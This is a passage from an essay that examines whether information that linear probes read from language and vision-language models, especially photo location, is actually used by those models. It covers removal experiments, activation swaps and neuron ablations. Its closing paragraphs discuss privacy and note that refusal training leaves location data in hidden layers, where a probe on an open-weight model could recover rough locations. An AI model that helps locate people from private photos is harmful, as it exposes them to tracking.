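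They applied this method to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words and has 768 activations per token.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
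| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can read where phrases start and end, but removing this information doesn't make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, although six cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

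The result also depends on the task. In the test above, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Location could likewise affect how a model answers "Where is this photo?" but not how it names the colour of a car.

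Probes sometimes find information that a model uses. Belinkov recounts an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement.

Researchers could adapt the removal method to photos by fitting a location probe, deleting its latitude and longitude directions, and repeating this until R² falls to zero. They would then ask the model where each photo was taken and what it shows. If the answers about place got much worse than after removing random directions, while the descriptions stayed accurate, that would suggest the model uses the deleted information. Researchers would also have to remove country information, since the country-mean baseline shows how well country labels alone can predict the coordinates.

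### Visual information that doesn't affect the answer

Image models also show a mismatch between what a probe can read and what the model uses. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) trained a linear probe for every token position and layer of a ViT to predict the object in a picture. They then deleted image tokens in order of their probe scores and measured how well the ViT still classified the pictures. The scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the ViT's decision, although in some layers the probes identified objects more accurately than a method based on the ViT's own output weights. That method did find the important tokens, and the ViT kept its accuracy after losing up to 60% of the others.

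Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed in six generative models, including LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the probabilities barely changed for 40% to 97% of the questions. On 83 such questions, linear probes on the models' image encoders distinguished blurred from sharp pictures with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' most likely next word changed in only 2% to 11% of these cases.

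Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 for each model. This overstates the difference, because random guessing gives a probe a score of 50%, while a model unaffected by the blur scores 0%. The 83 questions were also ones on which the blur had hardly affected Qwen3-VL, so that model's 2% is largely a result of the selection. The selection didn't use the other five models, so their 6% to 11% is better evidence. An unchanged answer can also be correct. If a blurred spoon is still recognizable, "yes" is the right answer for both pictures.

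### Swapping activations between photos

Locatelli and colleagues intervened on location itself in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They ranked the 2,048 activations in a layer of its language model by the absolute size of their weights in the location probe. They then ran a source photo and a target photo through the model. At layer 1, they replaced the highest-ranked share of the source photo's activations with the target's, ran the remaining layers and read the resulting caption.

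Replacing half of the activations for a photo of the Step Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt with those for the Trevi Fountain produced the caption "The image depicts the Step Pyramid, Rome, Italy". Other swaps were less precise. One produced a "Hagou Basil Mosque, Istanbul, Italy", and another, with a photo of St. Peter's Basilica as the target, overwrote the source entirely. Replacing 40% of the activations changed Cologne Cathedral's location to Paris, but replacing the same share did not change the Eiffel Tower's location to Cologne.

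A larger test used 51 famous sites, each paired with five targets in other countries. Removing the places that the model could not locate left 208 pairs. A swap counted as a success if the caption gave the target's location and kept the source's name. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for activations ranked by the probe and the second is for randomly chosen ones.

| Share replaced | Location changes | Name is kept | Both |
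|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% / 0% | 73% / 76% | 1% / 0% |
| 50% | 12% / 2% | 33% / 41% | 2% / 1% |
| 60% | 78% / 41% | 12% / 20% | 11% / 6% |
| 70% | 93% / 83% | 5% / 10% | 4% / 7% |
| 100% | 97% / 97% | 3% / 3% | 3% / 3% |

The pyramid example is therefore rare, since only 2% of swaps at the same share succeeded. Only exact name matches counted as successes, so misspelled names counted as failures and the true rates may be somewhat higher.

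At 60%, the probe's ranking clearly matters for changing the location, because the gap between 78% and 41% is far too large to be chance with 208 pairs. The gap in successes is much less certain, because 11% and 6% are about 23 and 12 pairs, and random activations do better at 70%.

The ranked activations also don't seem to separate location from the rest of the photo. Swapping the top-ranked 60% changes the location more often than swapping a random 60%, but it also erases the name more often. The ranked swap kept the name in 12% of pairs and changed the location in 78%. A random swap that kept the name equally often would change the location in about 75%, based on interpolation between the random results for 60% and 70%. The ranked activations appear to carry more of the photo's overall identity, so swapping fewer of them is enough to turn one landmark into another.

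It is also unclear what the swap replaced. According to the study's formula, it changed only the last token at layer 1, which would leave the source photo's information at every image position, available to later layers. One early vector would be unlikely to outweigh a whole photo, yet full replacement gave the target's location in 97% of pairs. The researchers may have swapped every position instead. Full replacement would then be the same as showing the model the target photo, and partial replacement would blend the two photos. The published code could show which positions were swapped.

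*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a swap that better isolates one property. To test how models represent which of two coloured squares is on the left, the researchers exchanged strips of image vectors between two pictures. Each strip replaced one containing a square of the same colour, so only the information about order changed, and the model's answer switched to the other square. A comparable test for location might use pictures of two similar subjects, such as Gothic churches in France and Germany.

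Another option is to move the activations along the probe's own directions instead of replacing them one by one. If a holds the source photo's activations, W the probe's weights, y the coordinates that the probe reads from a, and y′ the coordinates wanted, the smallest change that produces the new reading is

a′ = a + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(y′ − y)

This edit changes the hidden state along only the probe's two directions, out of 2,048. If the caption placed the pyramid in Rome but still described a pyramid, the model would be using something close to what the probe reads. Changes of the same size in random directions would serve as a control. If the caption didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might read location from other directions that correlate with the probe's.

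### Whether 40% of the activations are enough

The swap builds on the same study's finding that a probe comes close to its maximum R² with about 40% of the activations. Locatelli and colleagues ranked activations by probe weight in five models and refitted the probe on the top 10%, 20% and so on. They take this result as evidence that location information is concentrated in a compact subset of the activations.

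The size of a weight is a poor measure of importance unless all the activations have the same scale, and the study doesn't mention rescaling them. For example, with an activation that has a standard deviation of 10 and a weight of 0.5, a typical difference between photos would shift the prediction by 5 degrees. An activation with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 3 would shift it by only 0.3 degrees but rank higher. This flaw doesn't by itself undermine the 40% figure, since a better ranking might reach the same R² with fewer activations.

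The lack of a comparison with random subsets is a bigger problem. Activations in a layer often correlate with one another, so many different subsets could hold nearly the same information. If a random 40% did almost as well, the information would be widely spread and repeated, not concentrated. Fitting a probe on the 60% that the ranking leaves out would test this equally well. Also, 40% is still many activations for a target with two coordinates, about 307 in CLIP-large and 1,434 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

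The ranking is at least reproducible. When the researchers repeated the fit on landmarks with five random seeds, the top halves of the rankings for Qwen2.5-VL-3B shared roughly 80% of their members (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.67), compared with 50% expected by chance. However, activations with a small scale could receive large weights in every run, so the ranking's stability doesn't show that it measures importance.

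The swap results fit poorly with the idea that location information is concentrated. If the top 40% held nearly all the location information the model uses, replacing them should usually change the location in the caption, but it did so in only 1% of pairs. Either the remaining 60% also contain enough information to identify the place, or the model reads location differently from the probe. The two experiments may have used different layers, which could explain part of the mismatch.

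### Fine-tuning models to name the country

Locatelli and colleagues also tested whether models with higher probe scores do better when fine-tuned on a related task. They fine-tuned five models to name the country in landmark photos, using 3,992 photos from 51 countries, with at most 100 per country. The table compares accuracy on the test photos with the earlier R² on landmarks.

| Model | Country accuracy | Probe R² on landmarks |
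|---|---|---|
| ViT-MAE-large | 15% | 0.11 |
| ViT-large | 23% | 0.26 |
| DINOv2-large | 29% | 0.44 |
| DINOv2-giant | 32% | 0.48 |
| CLIP-large | 36% | 0.72 |

The two columns rank the models in the same order, and all five do far better than always guessing the same country, which would be right for about 2.5% of the photos. But the test set has only about 400 photos, so the accuracy gap between CLIP-large and DINOv2-giant could easily be chance. That gap is also much smaller than the one in R², perhaps because fine-tuning lets DINOv2 use location information that a linear probe can't read, or because the small training set limits CLIP's accuracy. Both models fitted their training photos almost perfectly, which is a sign of memorization.

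The matching order supports using probe scores to choose a model for geolocation. It doesn't show that any of these models used location information before fine-tuning, which changed their weights and trained them to name countries. The two measurements also overlap heavily, since both test how well features from the same encoders predict where a landmark is. An encoder with better features for most purposes would score higher on both. Researchers could test this explanation by fine-tuning the same models on an unrelated task, such as naming a building's type, and comparing the rankings.

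### Space neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2, a text-only model, for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a location probe. A neuron in an MLP layer uses its input weights to compute a weighted sum of the residual stream, transforms the result, and uses it to scale a fixed vector of output weights that it adds back to the stream. Projecting the model's activations onto these neurons' weights also gave values that tracked the true coordinates of places, for both cities and natural features. Because the weights come entirely from training to predict text, their alignment with the probe is evidence that the model itself reads or writes something like location.

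To test what such neurons do, Gurnee and Tegmark set two of them to zero, one at a time, while Llama-2 7B processed Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they list the ten contexts in which next-token prediction worsened most. For one neuron, all ten were about climate, and in seven the correct continuation was a code from the Köppen climate classification, such as "Aw" for a tropical savanna. For the other, the correct next word was "Europe" in five of the ten. In a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the loss for "Europe" rose by 1.97, so the word's probability fell to about a seventh of its original value.

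These contexts make sense for neurons that represent location, but they are the worst cases from a large collection of text. Zeroing almost any neuron would probably harm some predictions, and the researchers report neither the average effect nor a comparison with random neurons. In two of the ten contexts for the second neuron, the model had to predict a digit in a year, which has no obvious connection with geography.

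The strongest intervention in "Language Models Represent Space and Time" concerns time. The experiment fixed one "time neuron" at different values while the model completed the date of a famous song, film or book, and the predicted decade changed each time. Nine random neurons served as a comparison. The paper doesn't report the same test for a space neuron, such as changing its value while the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in". It still calls the existence of these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial features, which seems too confident for location.

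### Written answers and privacy

A model can also say in words where a photo was taken, and for famous sites its answer can be much more precise than a probe's estimate. When Locatelli and colleagues dropped the places that Qwen2.5-VL-3B could not locate, 208 of the 255 possible pairs remained, so the model must have recognized most of the sites. A caption that correctly names St. Peter's Basilica gives its position to within a few hundred metres. On the larger set of less famous landmarks, a probe on the same model has a median error of 1,029 kilometres. The probe, trained on about 4,000 photos, has to convert activations into two numbers, whereas the model can choose among all the place names it has learned.

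For less recognizable photos, it isn't clear whether probes or the models' written answers are more accurate. Evaluations of written answers, such as *GeoBiaset*, cover different models from the probe studies, so we can't compare their scores directly. A useful study would ask a model to name the country of each photo, train a probe to predict the country from the same model's hidden layers, and look for photos on which only the probe is right. Those photos would be the best candidates for cases where the model doesn't use the information it holds, and researchers could test them with an intervention. The probe should not read late layers when the model has been given a prompt, because those layers may already hold its answer.

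Locatelli and colleagues' probes have errors of about 1,000 kilometres, which makes them useless for finding someone's home. This supports a narrower concern than the researchers' warning that people could use these models to extract precise locations from photos, stalk individuals or carry out mass surveillance. The paper's impact statement refers to approximate locations, which is closer to the measured accuracy.

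Even a rough location can be sensitive, for example if it reveals which country a refugee or exiled journalist lives in. Someone with many photos from one account could also combine the predictions. If the errors were independent, averaging 100 predictions would reduce a typical error of 1,000 kilometres to about 100 kilometres. The gain would be smaller in practice because the predictions share some of their error, especially the bias towards Europe.

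Written answers are the more immediate risk for most people because anyone can type a question, while a probe requires access to the model's activations and some technical skill. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for a private photo's location, but refusing doesn't remove the information from the hidden layers. A user of an open-weight model could still fit a probe to those layers, although the location it recovered would be far less precise than a street address.
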